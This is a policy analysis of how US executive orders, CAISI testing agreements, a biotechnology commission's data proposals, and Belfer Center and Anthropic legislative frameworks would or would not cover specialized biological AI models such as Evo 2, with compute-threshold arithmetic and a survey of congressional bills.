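In October 2024, President Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI, known as NSM-25. According to CSIS, it gave NIST and its AI institute a leading role in testing frontier models for biological and other security risks, and the Action Plan later continued that work.

Trump replaced the memorandum on 5 June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) calls this a shift from governing AI cautiously to adopting it quickly. The Congressional Research Service's summary of the new memorandum describes instructions to give security agencies the best available models, make sure those systems are reliable and controllable, and protect data centers, but does not mention biological testing.

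The revocation of Executive Order 14110 removed presidential backing for the biological tasks Biden had given agencies, although agencies may have finished some of them or continued them under other powers. CAISI's role in testing survived because it also rests on the Action Plan and on instructions from the Commerce Secretary.

The other effort dealt with specialized models directly. On 4 October 2024, the AI Safety Institute requested public comment on safety considerations for chemical and biological AI models, and the Center replied in December. On 15 January 2025, five days before Trump took office, the institute also sought comment on a broader draft guide on misuse, which included an appendix on biological risks.

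Two months later, Hopkins and colleagues urged the new administration to continue this work. They wanted the institute to write guidance extending the 2024 policy on risky pathogen research to computational work in both private and public laboratories. The administration did nearly the opposite in July 2026, when its new research policy dropped the voluntary advice that the Center had hoped to build on. When the Center reviewed the Action Plan in 2025, it did not mention any finished method for assessing biological models that had come from the request for comment.

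### Which biological models to test

The Center suggests using several factors together to choose the few biological models that need a CAISI evaluation. It lists the factors without explaining each one, so the table gives likely reasons for them.

| Factor | Why it could matter |
|---|---|
| Biological training data | A model trained on viruses that infect people may learn more dangerous skills than a larger one trained on plants |
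| Generality | A model that works across many organisms and tasks has more possible misuses than one built to improve a single enzyme |
| Interoperability with other models | A chatbot that can operate the biological model could put it within reach of people with less training |
| Agency | A model that carries out a series of steps by itself demands less skill from its user |
| Compute and parameters | Larger models are often more capable, and both figures are easy to compare |

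CAISI would then approach the developers of the models it picked and offer to help evaluate them.

The Center gives no weights or cut-offs for its factors, so two officials could apply them and pick different models. This does little harm in a voluntary program, because CAISI can offer a free test without a precise definition. A legal duty needs one, because developers have to know whether the duty applies to them. The 2023 order ran into this difficulty with mid-sized protein models, and testing by agreement mostly avoids it.

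CSIS would have CAISI test only the most powerful biological design tools, identified by measures such as training compute and dataset size. These are simpler and easier to apply than the Center's factors, but they don't account for what is in the data. Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data, so the model predicts their sequences poorly. Under the CSIS measures, it would still be among the first models tested, while a small model trained only on human viruses might be missed.

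CSIS gives a good reason to test Evo 2 anyway. The developers of the first Evo model also left out these viruses, then published the model's weights. Within weeks, other scientists had trained it further on viruses that infect humans. Those viruses were from a harmless family, but someone else could choose a dangerous one. CAISI would therefore learn little from testing only the released version of an open model. It would also have to train the model further, as an outsider might, and test it again.

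Another problem is the scope of CAISI's mandate, which covers "commercial" AI systems. CSIS finds it unclear whether that includes models from universities and nonprofits, or models that a company releases for noncommercial use only, such as the open version of ESM3. A strict reading would exclude Evo 2 altogether. CSIS wants CAISI to adopt the broader reading and to share the work with TRAINS and, for open models, with AI safety institutes in other countries.

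CSIS also writes that the most powerful tools "should require testing". But it assigns the testing to CAISI, which has no power to require anything, and it does not say what law would grant that power. Without such a law, its proposal depends on developers' consent, much as the Center's does.

### What the White House did in 2026

In early May 2026, the administration was reported to be considering mandatory government review of AI models before release, after Anthropic developed Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities. Trump chose a voluntary system instead, and on 2 June he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order's section on model review ends by stating that it does not authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

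The review would work like this:

1. Security agencies develop a classified way to measure a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
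4. The government and the developer may together choose partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, to receive the model early.

The order does not mention biology or CAISI. It covers models based on their hacking ability, so a DNA model that could design a pandemic virus would not qualify unless it was also good at breaking into computers. The Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency take the lead, and NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has a consulting role.

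On 3 August the White House said it had finished the voluntary framework. Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026) reports that it did not release the document, the measures it would use or a start date. In a 9 September letter, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026), advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished that month. The framework could in principle go further than the order and cover biology, but the order does not instruct the agencies to do that.

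Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge how good the testing is. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes independent assessors from federally funded research centers. Biology testing would face the same problem, and officials would have even better reasons to classify test details.

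#### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026) summed up the accord's message to the industry partly as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

Under the accord quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company will monitor its models in "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". An internal team will check that the controls work, an outside auditor will check them again, and a committee of the board will oversee both. The companies also agreed to meet and develop common standards.

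The commitments apply to companies that train and deploy frontier models, and the published terms do not mention specialized biological models. A signatory that also makes a protein model could apply the same controls to it, but the terms do not clearly require this. The accord also gives the government no part in the testing. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no government-appointed auditor and sets no single test method, so two companies could both claim to monitor biosecurity while measuring different things.

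The accord's signatories also differ from the companies that have testing agreements with CAISI. Microsoft has such an agreement, but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the company's chief executive attended the event and did not sign. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but were not among the five companies with CAISI agreements in May. The Arc Institute and Biohub, which matter more for biological models than several of these companies, are on neither list.

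### Developers can decline

The obvious weakness of testing by agreement is that a developer can decline. The Congressional Research Service warns that the June order could leave gaps if major developers refuse to take part, if officials define covered models too narrowly, or if 30 days is too short to find the dangers. The definition of covered models excludes all biological models, so whether their developers would cooperate hardly matters for now.

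Developers of biological models have so far given little sign that they would agree to testing if CAISI began inviting them. CSIS cites an Epoch AI survey of 370 biological models in which fewer than 3 percent had any safeguards, such as safety evaluations, limits on access or the removal of dangerous training data. Many of those models are small, specialized tools that need no safeguards, so the figure exaggerates the problem. Still, it shows that developers seldom take such precautions without being asked. Some might accept if CAISI asked, especially university groups that could not afford their own security evaluation.

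Supporters can reply that agreements let government scientists test a model themselves, often before release and with its safeguards off, whereas the 2023 reporting duty left testing to the companies. The scientists can try things the developer did not think of and bring in experts with access to classified information about real threats. Officials would probably have learned more from one such test of Evo 2 than from a dozen completed reporting forms.

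This is a persuasive defense of testing but a much weaker argument against reporting. The government can have both, and for a few months it did, since OpenAI and Anthropic signed their first agreements in August 2024, while Biden's order was still in force. Reporting also helps with testing, because CAISI needs to know that a model exists before it can ask to test it. University groups usually announce their models in scientific papers, but a drug company may train a powerful model and never mention it in public.

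CAISI can test an open model without an agreement once it is released, because anyone can download it. But if the test shows that the model is dangerous, other people already have copies that the developer cannot take back. An agreement is therefore most useful before an open model is released, when the developer is free to refuse testing.

A developer that agrees to a test can still ignore the result. NIST speaks of "voluntary product improvements", and the agreements are not a licensing system. But the Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, and suggests that Congress consider how such actions affect companies' behavior. A large company may well cooperate with CAISI partly because it knows the government can take such actions. A university laboratory with a DNA model has less reason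 to expect them.

Federal agencies could also make testing a condition of their grants, much as the Center proposes for controlled access to dangerous datasets. A grant-funded laboratory training one of the few models on CAISI's list would then have to let CAISI examine it before release. Testing would no longer be voluntary for these laboratories, and the condition would not apply to companies that train their models with private money.

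## The biotechnology commission's view: build data and standards first

CAISI cannot judge a biological model without reliable laboratory results to compare its predictions with. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), a temporary body that Congress created to advise it, wants the government to organize such data, but mainly to help American scientists train better models, because the commissioners fear that China will overtake the United States in biotechnology.

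### The commission and its deadline

Congress set up the commission in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2022, one of the yearly laws that set military policy. Its main report, *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (NSCEB, 2025), lists 11 commissioners. Four are members of Congress, two from each party. Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, is the chair, and the other legislators are Senator Alex Padilla and Representatives Stephanie Bice and Ro Khanna. The remaining seven commissioners come from industry, universities and the defense and intelligence agencies. They include Michelle Rozo, the vice chair, and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google.

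The commissioners and their staff interviewed more than 1,800 people before publishing the report in April 2025, and they endorsed it unanimously. The report contains 49 recommendations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2025), and asks for at least $15 billion over five years. The commission cannot make rules or spend that money itself, so it can only try to persuade Congress and the administration to act.

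It has little time left to do so. According to its report, the commission would dissolve 18 months after publication, in October 2026, but its September newsletter gave the end of its authority as 31 December 2026 (NSCEB, 2026). Sponsors will have to reintroduce any of its bills that have not passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

### Falling behind as the danger

The commissioners begin their case with a hypothetical crisis. Researchers in Shanghai develop a drug that in effect cures cancer, and Americans come to rely on it. Then tensions rise over Taiwan, China stops exporting the drug, and the US government has to choose between its citizens' health and its foreign policy. They cite a real precedent from late 2024, when China cut off American access to gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need.

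The commission expects China to do the same with biotechnology and thinks it has already made substantial progress. In 2010, American researchers published 45 percent of the most highly cited papers in synthetic biology and Chinese researchers published 13 percent. By 2023, the Chinese share was 60 percent and the American share was 7 percent. The report also cites a 2024 industry survey in which 79 percent of US biopharmaceutical companies depended on Chinese contractors for at least part of their manufacturing.

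AI adds to the commissioners' worry because they expect it to turn biology into a field where engineers design things instead of finding them by trial and error. They cite BioMap, which co-developed the very large protein model xTrimoPGLM-100B, and they see a Chinese model of that size as evidence that the United States is losing its lead.

The evidence is uneven. The survey counts companies that buy one ingredient from China together with companies that could make nothing without China. The commissioners are also inconsistent, writing in their opening letter that the United States is falling behind in key areas and in a later chapter that it still leads the world. This inconsistency doesn't undermine their argument, because depending on a rival for medicine is dangerous whichever country is ahead.

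The commission's report is less helpful on biological models. The commissioners take biological weapons seriously, and they imagine an adversary engineering a pathogen that nobody could trace. They propose mastering the technology and building better defenses. That is a reasonable response to a hostile state, which would train its own models whatever Congress did, but it doesn't address a person who downloads an American model and misuses it.

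### Biological data as a strategic resource

The report uses NIST's definition of biological data, which covers information "derived from the structure, function, or process of a biological system(s)" and its descriptors. The information must have been measured, collected or compiled for analysis. The definition includes anything from a virus genome to the yield of a fermentation tank.

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-shape model, is the commission's best example of why such data matters. Its developers relied on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures that laboratories had mostly worked out one at a time over decades. Contributors had to follow strict rules for data quality and description, so a computer could learn from the whole collection. Most federal data is harder to use. The National Institutes of Health has one of the world's most comprehensive collections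 of genomes, but it is spread over several databases that were not designed to work together. According to the commissioners, a researcher may need months to gather the data for a single question.

The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC 2026) agrees that biological AI models need large and varied datasets to find anything new and to limit bias.

The first of the commission's two main remedies is a "Web of Biological Data", which would give researchers a single point of entry to data from many sources. The Energy Department would choose one of its national laboratories to run it. The web would start with data from federally funded research and add other sources later. It would also offer computing tools.

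The second is a set of NIST standards for "AI-ready" data. The commission wants the definition to require, at a minimum, that the data:

- work with the Web of Biological Data;
- be available within a year of collection through a programming interface, which lets software fetch the data automatically;
- carry descriptions that a computer can read;
- allow researchers to convert them to a common scale and combine them with other datasets;
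- include all the experiment's controls and outputs;
- be available in raw form.

NIST would spend two years writing and testing the definition, then three more putting it into effect. Laboratories that produce large biological datasets with federal money would have to comply, with exemptions granted case by case. Like the administration's rules for risky experiments, this would be a condition of funding, but it would require scientists to share more.

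The commission also wants new data. The Interior Department would sequence organisms on public lands, and the National Science Foundation would pay for at least five new "cloud labs", automated laboratories that researchers operate remotely. These resources would be for Americans and their partners. The commissioners complain that China collects other countries' public data while closing off its own, and they want Congress to check whether existing laws prevent China from getting sensitive American data.

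### One office for biotechnology and one body for biosecurity

Many agencies handle some part of biotechnology, but none is in charge. The commission proposes a National Biotechnology Coordination Office in the White House, with a director appointed by the president. The director would write a national strategy, advise on research, simplify product regulation and assess what new biotechnologies mean for national security. The National Biotechnology Initiative Act, which members of Congress introduced after the report came out, would create this office.

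The commissioners found that the agencies responsible for biosecurity often treat it as a side task, so they suggest giving safety mainly to a different body, a single organization that would probably sit in the Commerce Department. This organization would look for emerging risks, fund research on safety tools, spread good practice and work with other countries. It would also take over existing rules, including the controls on listed pathogens, and enforce screening of DNA orders. The commission supports a separate bill on screening.

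The new body would run "a comprehensive licensing system" for laboratories at the two highest levels of biological containment, a much stronger power than any in the administration's current approach. The commission's outline does not limit licensing to federally funded laboratories, so a private company that now falls outside the July 2026 research policy could need a license to run a laboratory at those levels, though not to train a model.

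#### What the commission says about AI models

In the report's section on preventing harm, the commissioners propose no license, compute threshold or reporting duty for AI models. They write that biosecurity practices and policies "must evolve" as researchers develop new design tools, including "AI-powered protein design", but they do not say how the rules for the models themselves should change. Their most concrete suggestion about the models is that the new body work with cybersecurity officials on policies involving "biological algorithms and data", which seems to be about protecting models from theft or tampering.

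The commission criticizes the government for taking a year after ChatGPT's release to set up the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI. It argues that this slow reaction lowered confidence in the government's ability to oversee a powerful technology. It wants to avoid repeating that in biology, where it thinks a moratorium would cause researchers to lose time, money and public trust. This argument for preparing early could also support a light reporting rule for biological models.

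A chart in the same section lists the "Executive Order on Safe and Secure AI" among the government's scattered biosecurity activities. Trump had revoked Biden's similarly named order more than two months before the report appeared. The commissioners do not call for restoring the order's biological threshold or explain why they would do without it.

### The bills

Members of Congress have turned the data recommendations into several bills. The four below matter most for biological models.

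| Bill | Main task | Agency | Introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act (S. 4069, H.R. 7907) | Define AI-ready biological data and apply the standard to some federally funded research | NIST | Both chambers, early 2026 |
| Web of Biological Data Act (S. 4770, H.R. 9307) | Build a single point of entry to biological data | Energy Department | Both chambers, 11 June 2026 |
| SCALE Biology Act (H.R. 8981) | Create a program for measurement standards in biology | NIST | House, 21 May 2026 |
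| America's Living Library Act (S. 4023, H.R. 7832) | Collect, catalog and sequence organisms on public lands | Interior Department, in the commission's original proposal | Both chambers, early 2026 |

The first of these would give NIST two years to define AI-ready biological data, according to NSCEB's summary, *AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act of 2026* (2026). NIST would then decide which federally funded projects must comply, considering the size of the grant, the amount and type of data, and the recipients' skills. A large laboratory measuring the effects of 100,000 mutations might have to deliver its results in the standard format, while a small group with a modest grant might not. NIST would report to Congress every year, and Congress's auditors would review the program within five years.

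The Web of Biological Data Act has a longer timetable. NSCEB's *Congress Takes Steps to Make Biological Data a Strategic National Resource* (2026) describes a pilot within one year that would cover a few kinds of data and include cybersecurity safeguards. The national laboratory would have five years to complete the full system, so if Congress passed the bill early in 2027, the system would be due in 2032.

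*Bipartisan Bill Intends to Advance U.S. Leadership in Biotechnology* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026) reports that Representatives April McClain Delaney and Jay Obernolte introduced the SCALE Biology Act to create a federal program in biometrology, the science of measurement in engineering biology. The program would also produce guidance on developing biotechnology safely. Of the four bills, this one comes closest to addressing the risks of misuse, although its guidance would not impose any duty.

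The commission's summaries of the other three do not define biological AI models or include any requirements for their developers. The requirements would apply to agencies and to scientists who produce data with federal money. A company could train a model of any size on the resulting data without telling the government.

None of the four appears to have become law. AIP's *Web of Biological Data Act of 2026* (2026), an entry in a science-policy tracker, showed no action on the Senate version between its introduction and August 2026. Across all its recommendations, NSCEB had counted 26 enacted provisions that at least partly reflect them by 1 August, but it did not say how many concern data.

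Supporters have also tried the yearly defense authorization bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Young and Padilla filed the Web of Biological Data as an amendment to it in the summer of 2025, according to Axios (2025). They introduced it as a separate bill the following June, so the amendment probably failed. NSCEB (2026) reported in July 2026 that the armed services committees of both chambers had put several biotechnology provisions into their drafts of the next defense bill. The Senate committee's provisions focus on the military and intelligence agencies, whereas the data bills would set up systems for civilian researchers as well.

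The White House's AI Action Plan already includes four of the commission's recommendations, according to ECO Magazine's *AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act Introduced to Support US Leadership*, and bills now exist to write all four into law. Agencies can start work on data standards without a statute, but a statute would give them a deadline and make the work harder for a later president to drop.

### OpenAI's endorsement

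On 15 September 2026 OpenAI endorsed three bills on biological data and measurement: the AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act, the Web of Biological Data Act and the SCALE Biology Act. The company said they would help to prevent AI from accelerating the threat of biological weapons, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Bills in US Congress on AI and biological weapon threats*. Richard Johnson, who leads OpenAI's work on reducing national security risks, explained the link in remarks reported by the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio.hu. He said such data and standards would let people continuously measure how models' capabilities and biological risks are changing.

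Testers can measure progress in biological AI models by keeping secret some laboratory results on how thousands of mutations affect a protein, then asking each new model to predict them. If this year's model does much better than last year's, its ability has grown, and officials can look at what else it might now do. But if the results come from several laboratories that each measured something slightly different, nobody can tell whether the model improved or the test got easier. Common standards would remove that doubt, which is why Johnson's argument fits the SCALE Biology Act best.

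The other two bills would help less. Data that developers can download makes a poor test, because they may train their models on the answers. The most useful tests would also need results from dangerous pathogens, which testers would have to keep in a restricted collection, and the commission's summaries of the two bills do not mention one. Protein measurements would show little about how well a chatbot guides a beginner through laboratory work, a risk that applies more directly to OpenAI's main products. The measurements would be more relevant where a chatbot operates a biological model for its user.

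OpenAI also has an interest in the three bills, since they would cost it almost nothing and it could train on the data. But it does not seem to be offering them as a substitute for regulation. On the same day, it backed a provision in another bill that would require leading AI companies to accept independent evaluators, and the week before it had called for mandatory national safety rules.

### The same data could train more dangerous models

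A model trained on good data about viruses will be better at designing vaccines, and probably viruses too. If the government collects, cleans and connects such data, it will also help anyone who wants to build a model without Evo 2's weakness on human viruses.

The commission's own argument makes this concern hard to dismiss, because if researchers now lose months putting datasets together, so does a person who wants to train a dangerous model. A defender of the bills can answer that many virus genomes are already public, and that anyone able to train a large model can probably clean up a few databases. That answer is fair for existing genomes but weaker for data from new experiments on what each mutation does, since a genome alone doesn't show which changes would help a virus spread or escape immunity.

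The commissioners want the web to have access controls from the start, in proportion to how sensitive each kind of data is, with most decisions made case by case. But their examples of sensitive data are medical records, human genomes and trade secrets such as manufacturing conditions. In the section on China, they define "sensitive biological data" as data that could identify a person or group. That definition excludes measurements showing how to make a bird flu virus spread between people.

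The bills' sponsors have the same concerns. When they introduced the Web of Biological Data Act, they spoke of protecting privacy and keeping American data from the Chinese Communist Party. In the commission's summary of the AI-ready bill, the passage on exemptions covers the burden on researchers but not withholding results that might be dangerous.

The access tiers that biosecurity researchers have proposed would fill this gap. Plant genomes and most microbial data could stay open, and only a small set of results on dangerous viruses would be limited to vetted users. Because the commission wants the web to offer computing as well as data, those users could train their models on the national laboratory's computers without downloading the data. Officials would still have to decide what happens to the finished model, which may retain much of what it learned from the restricted data.

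Neither bill would need much rewriting. The Energy Department could set the tiers during the one-year pilot, and NIST could use its power to consider the "type" of data to exempt hazardous results from the sharing rule. As the commission describes the bills, though, both steps would be optional. Vaccine researchers need the same virus data and would have to wait for approval to use it. The delay would affect few of them if the restricted set were small, but the web would lose some of its useful data if cautious officials kept restricting more.

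## The case for legal duties on developers

Better data and standards would let officials measure biological AI models more accurately, but developers could still refuse to take part in testing. Grant conditions do not bind a company funded by investors. Some states have passed safety laws for the largest AI developers, but a nationwide duty to test would require an act of Congress, which has not been passed. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), updated on 16 November, reports that Congress has enacted no law establishing broad regulatory authority over AI, in biology or more generally.

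Two proposals from the summer of 2026 would change that. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report for Harvard's Belfer Center, calls for binding rules for AI models above set levels of computing power and biological capability. The project's leader, Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, was Biden's homeland security adviser when he signed the 2023 order. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude chatbots, published a framework of duties for itself and its largest competitors. The two proposals would place most of the same duties on big AI companies, but the Belfer group would also regulate specialized biological models, which Anthropic would mostly leave alone for now.

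### Why promises may fall short

A company that tests its model for dangerous abilities pays for the tests, but the benefit, a lower risk of engineered disease, goes to the public. A competitor that skips the tests saves money and releases sooner. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. A legal duty would stop it by imposing the same cost on every competitor.

Supporters of legal duties give several examples of companies retreating from voluntary safety measures. OpenAI released its GPT-4.1 model in 2025 without a safety report. In early 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy, replacing commitments to pause development with reporting and plans for reducing risk. An independent index in July 2026 gave no leading AI company a grade above C+.

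Those examples all concern general-purpose models, but something similar happened in biology. Google DeepMind first offered AlphaFold 3, its protein-structure model, only through a website, so outsiders could use it but not copy or adapt it. Researchers reasonably objected, since they could not run the model independently, and the company released the code and let academics apply for the weights. Still, a developer that restricts a model voluntarily can expect its users to push back, and it has no legal obligation to cite in response.

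The case for a legal duty may be stronger for biological models than for chatbots. Chatbot companies have customers and a reputation to protect, and state safety laws already cover the largest companies. A university group that publishes a protein model gets the same citations whether or not it tested the model for misuse, which may help explain why so few biological models have documented safeguards.

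The Belfer group also compares AI with medicine. The federal government has overseen vaccines and similar products since 1902, and the group argues that clear rules gave companies a predictable way to sell products people trusted. The comparison works only partly, because patients care whether their own vaccine is safe, but a protein model doesn't endanger the chemist who uses it. Regulation would therefore do less to attract users to biological models. For the same reason, users are unlikely to demand safety tests, so a law may be the only way to get those tests done.

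### The Belfer Center's proposal

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want Congress to put one federal body in charge, and they suggest CAISI, which now tests models only by agreement. It would decide which models to cover, test them, review companies' internal controls and fine those that break the rules. The developer of a covered model would have to:

- test it for biological and chemical misuse before release, keep the results, and test again after major updates;
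- publish a safety protocol describing which capabilities it considers dangerous and how it limits them;
- watch for misuse after release;
- report serious incidents quickly, including theft of a model, failed safeguards and newly discovered dangerous abilities.

Cloud companies and some research institutions would have to report incidents too.

The most important recommendation for biological models covers those too small to meet a general compute threshold. The new body could regulate them for "exceeding capabilities specific to biology or having been trained on biological data". Read literally, the second criterion covers every protein model, including one a graduate student trains on a laptop. This is probably unintended, since the report says elsewhere that duties should increase with capability and risk. But it suggests no number for either the compute or the capability threshold, and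 leaves both to the regulator.

They do specify that the biological tests should examine whether a model can write usable instructions for making or altering a pathogen, help a nonexpert with practical laboratory skills, make a pathogen more harmful or better at evading immunity, or get around existing safety controls. The first two tests suit chatbots but not a DNA model such as Evo 2, which would appear harmless on both no matter what it could design.

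#### Controlled access and lawsuits

The Belfer group would also control who can use the riskiest models. It wants binding national standards with several levels of access, similar to the biosafety levels that laboratories follow. Anyone might use a low-risk model, while a more dangerous one would require proof of identity, institutional affiliation and an approved project. The government could run a secure platform for developers that cannot afford their own. If a user kept asking for versions of a viral protein that antibodies would miss, the platform's operator could notice the pattern, ask for more identification and suspend the account unless the answers were satisfactory.

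Lawsuits would be a backup, because a court can act only after someone has been harmed. The victim must also show that a model's output contributed to the injury, which would be very hard after an epidemic. The report describes two ways to make such cases easier to win. Under one, which follows a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, courts would presume that a developer had been careless if it had skipped required tests or had no safety plan. The developer could try to prove otherwise.

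The stricter option borrows from the law on wild animals. A person who keeps a tiger pays for the damage it does, however strong the cage, and some legal scholars consider AI models similarly unpredictable. This rule could do more harm than good in biology. A nonprofit that gives its model away has no sales revenue to pay for damages or insurance, so it might stop publishing even harmless models.

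### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic's proposal would cover only developers that build AI models needing more than 10^25 operations to train and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies would test for four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control over AI systems, and AI that automates research in ways that make the other three worse.

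Developers would have to publish a safety framework, a report with each major new model and an overall risk report at least every six months. They would have to report serious incidents to the government within 15 days. Within six months of the law's passage, each would also have to engage an independent evaluator, who would see the company's unredacted risk report, examine its best models and publish a review. Fines would rise with repeated violations and with the company's worldwide revenue.

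Anthropic also says that the government should be able to stop a dangerous release, a power the 2023 order did not grant. In one of several versions it proposes, an agency could act if a company had not completed its reports, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little access, or if either the company or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could then fine the company or bar it from releasing more covered models until it fixed the problem. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict models already in use.

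To prevent abuse, Congress could require the agency to go to court before acting, or forbid it from acting on its own assessment of the risk. But the second safeguard would leave the agency unable to act if government scientists found a danger that the company and its evaluator had both missed. Anthropic partly addresses this problem by suggesting that a government body could eventually do the evaluations itself.

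The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* notes that these rules would apply to Anthropic's own business, and that the company has used its support for them to distinguish itself from competitors that lobby against oversight. Anthropic already publishes safety policies and reports, so complying might cost it less than it would cost a competitor that does not. That is a reason to check the details for advantages to Anthropic, but the duties could still be good ones.

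In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to override many state AI laws, in a plan that contained no biological safeguards. The Belfer group and Anthropic both propose that Congress override state laws only if it first passes a strong federal law.

### Where the two proposals part

Training Evo 2 took less than a quarter of the compute in Anthropic's threshold, and its developer, the Arc Institute, is far below both the revenue and research budget thresholds. The institute would therefore have no obligations to the government under Anthropic's framework, but the Belfer proposal would let a regulator require it to test Evo 2 before release.

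A large company's biological models might still come under Anthropic's rules through the six-monthly risk report, which is supposed to consider all the models that a covered company offers to outsiders. If Google qualified, it would probably have to discuss the biological risks of AlphaFold there, even though AlphaFold needed far less compute than a chatbot. A university with an equally capable model would not have to write a report.

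Anthropic bases its thresholds on its current understanding of what it takes to train a potentially dangerous model. It accepts that the necessary compute may fall and that a capability threshold "may make sense" later. It also calls for DNA screening, disease surveillance and stockpiles of protective equipment, which would help whichever model an attacker used. This position is coherent if large general-purpose models are the main biological danger. If a specialized model turned out to be the greater danger, no one would have a duty under Anthropic's framework to examine it.

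### Why a threshold of 10^26 misses biological models

Most proposed federal duties start at 10^26 operations, far more than were used to train the largest version of Evo 2. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters, multiplied by the number of tokens, the small units of data on which a model trains. That version of Evo 2 has about 40 billion parameters and trained on about 9.3 trillion tokens, each a single letter of DNA. This gives about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, close to the reported 2.25 × 10^24. To reach 10^26 with the same data, the model would have needed about 1.8 trillion parameters, some 45 times as many.

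A duty that starts at 10^26 operations could miss biological models for a long time, and there is no reason to think they become dangerous only at that scale. At the eight- to tenfold yearly growth that Epoch AI earlier estimated, they would close the 45-fold gap to that threshold in less than two years. But Evo 2 used less than two and a half times as much compute as ESM3, which appeared the year before, so compute growth among the largest models may already have slowed.

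#### A biological clause that changes little

The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* seems at first to solve this problem. Mitt Romney introduced it with four other senators from both parties on 19 December 2024. Its definition mentions models "designed to produce outputs relating to biology", but a model must meet three conditions before the bill covers it:

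1. its training used more than 10^26 operations;
2. it is either a capable general-purpose model or one designed for biology, chemistry, nuclear work or hacking;
3. people in the United States can use it.

The biological clause is only one way to meet the second condition. It matters for a very large protein model, whose developer could otherwise argue that the model is not general-purpose. The 2023 order allowed a similar argument. But Evo 2 fails the first condition, so the clause does not affect it.

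Congress could fix this by giving biological models their own, lower threshold. A threshold of 10^23, the level in the 2023 order, would bring both Evo 2 and ESM3 under the bill. The bill's test of purpose might also work better than the order's test of whether most of the training data was biological. Galactica, the language model that was probably not covered by the order's test, might well count as designed to produce biological outputs.

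A lower threshold would need narrower wording, however. "Relating to biology" could describe a homework tutor or a program that reads X-rays. That hardly matters at 10^26, where the bill covers general-purpose models anyway, but at 10^23 the phrase could cover many harmless products. A clause about designing or altering DNA, RNA or proteins would match the danger more closely.

### The bills in Congress

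The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* is the toughest of the current bills on frontier developers. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it on 29 September 2025. The Energy Department would set up a testing program within 90 days of enactment, and every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to join. Developers would have to hand over their code, training data and weights on request. Anyone who released a model without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day.

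The bill sets no standard that a model must pass, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a model with terrible test results. Its main purpose is to gather evidence for Congress, and the department would have 360 days to recommend permanent rules. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The text never mentions biology, though the threat it describes of adversaries turning AI into a weapon could include biological weapons.

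Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) objects that compulsory disclosure with a penalty is already regulation and would certainly lead to more. It also notes that the bill provides no new money. The first objection is largely correct, but the sponsors want more regulation, since their bill asks for recommendations on licensing and even possible nationalization. The lack of money is a bigger practical problem, because the Energy Department would have to test the world's most advanced models out of its existing budget.

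The other bills mostly assign work to agencies. According to the Congressional Research Service, S. 3952 would have NIST develop AI standards and evaluation tools, and includes provisions to guard against the use of AI for chemical or biological threats. S. 4363, Senator Tim Kaine's Engineering Biology Readiness Act, would have agencies study the risks of engineered organisms and recommend changes to the law. The table also includes two bills on health and terrorism, a House transparency bill, and Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft TRUMP AMERICA AI Act.

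| Bill | Whom it covers, and the threshold | Duty and penalty | Latest status | Would it catch a model trained only on biological data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Join federal testing and supply data on request; at least $1 million a day for violations | In committee, with no markup by August 2026 | Only above 10^26, about 45 times Evo 2 |
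| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (S. 5616) | Developers of general-purpose models, or models designed for biology and other listed fields, above 10^26 | Submit test results and undergo review before release; a Commerce office could forbid release, and a separate section sets penalties | Expired in January 2025; no sign of reintroduction | Only above 10^26, despite the biological clause |
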